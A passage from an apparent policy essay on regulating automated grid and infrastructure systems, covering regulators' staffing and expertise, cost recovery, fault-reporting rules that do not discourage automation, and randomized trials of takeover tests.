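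Regulators may also lack the expertise to understand the data they collect. In Britain, 12 regulators share this work. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, cites the more than 100 technical specialists at the country's AI Security Institute and promises a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Dividing 100 specialists among the 12 regulators would give each about eight and would require the institute to give up all its other work.

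The bill would let regulators recover their full costs from the companies they oversee. This would help them hire, although they would still compete with technology companies for staff. Regulators could also share experts, as the organizations behind the Iberian blackout panel did, so that none had to employ them all permanently. Enforcing simple requirements, such as reporting intervention counts, takes less expertise than judging a learned model.

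### Discouraging useful automation

If regulators required companies to report only what their automation did, companies could avoid the paperwork by making repairs by hand or leaving small faults alone. That would be bad in a case like Spain's, where the grid needed more automatic voltage control. The rule could also slow adoption of systems like Narya, which reduced interruptions in randomized tests.

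Operators should therefore have to report a fault whether software corrects it, a person corrects it or nobody does. An operator that replaced manual repairs with automation would then report about as many faults as before, with fewer of them reaching users. This data would also help regulators recognize when automation was working well.

Takeover tests and limits on removing capacity are harder to make neutral, because they apply only to automated systems. A regulator could start with the operators whose failure would cause the most harm, impose the requirement on a randomly chosen half of them for two years, and compare the two groups. The comparison would probably show whether the requirement delayed useful automation. Two years would be too short to find out whether large failures had become rarer, so the regulator would have to judge the benefit from controlled tests of how much each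 system can survive.
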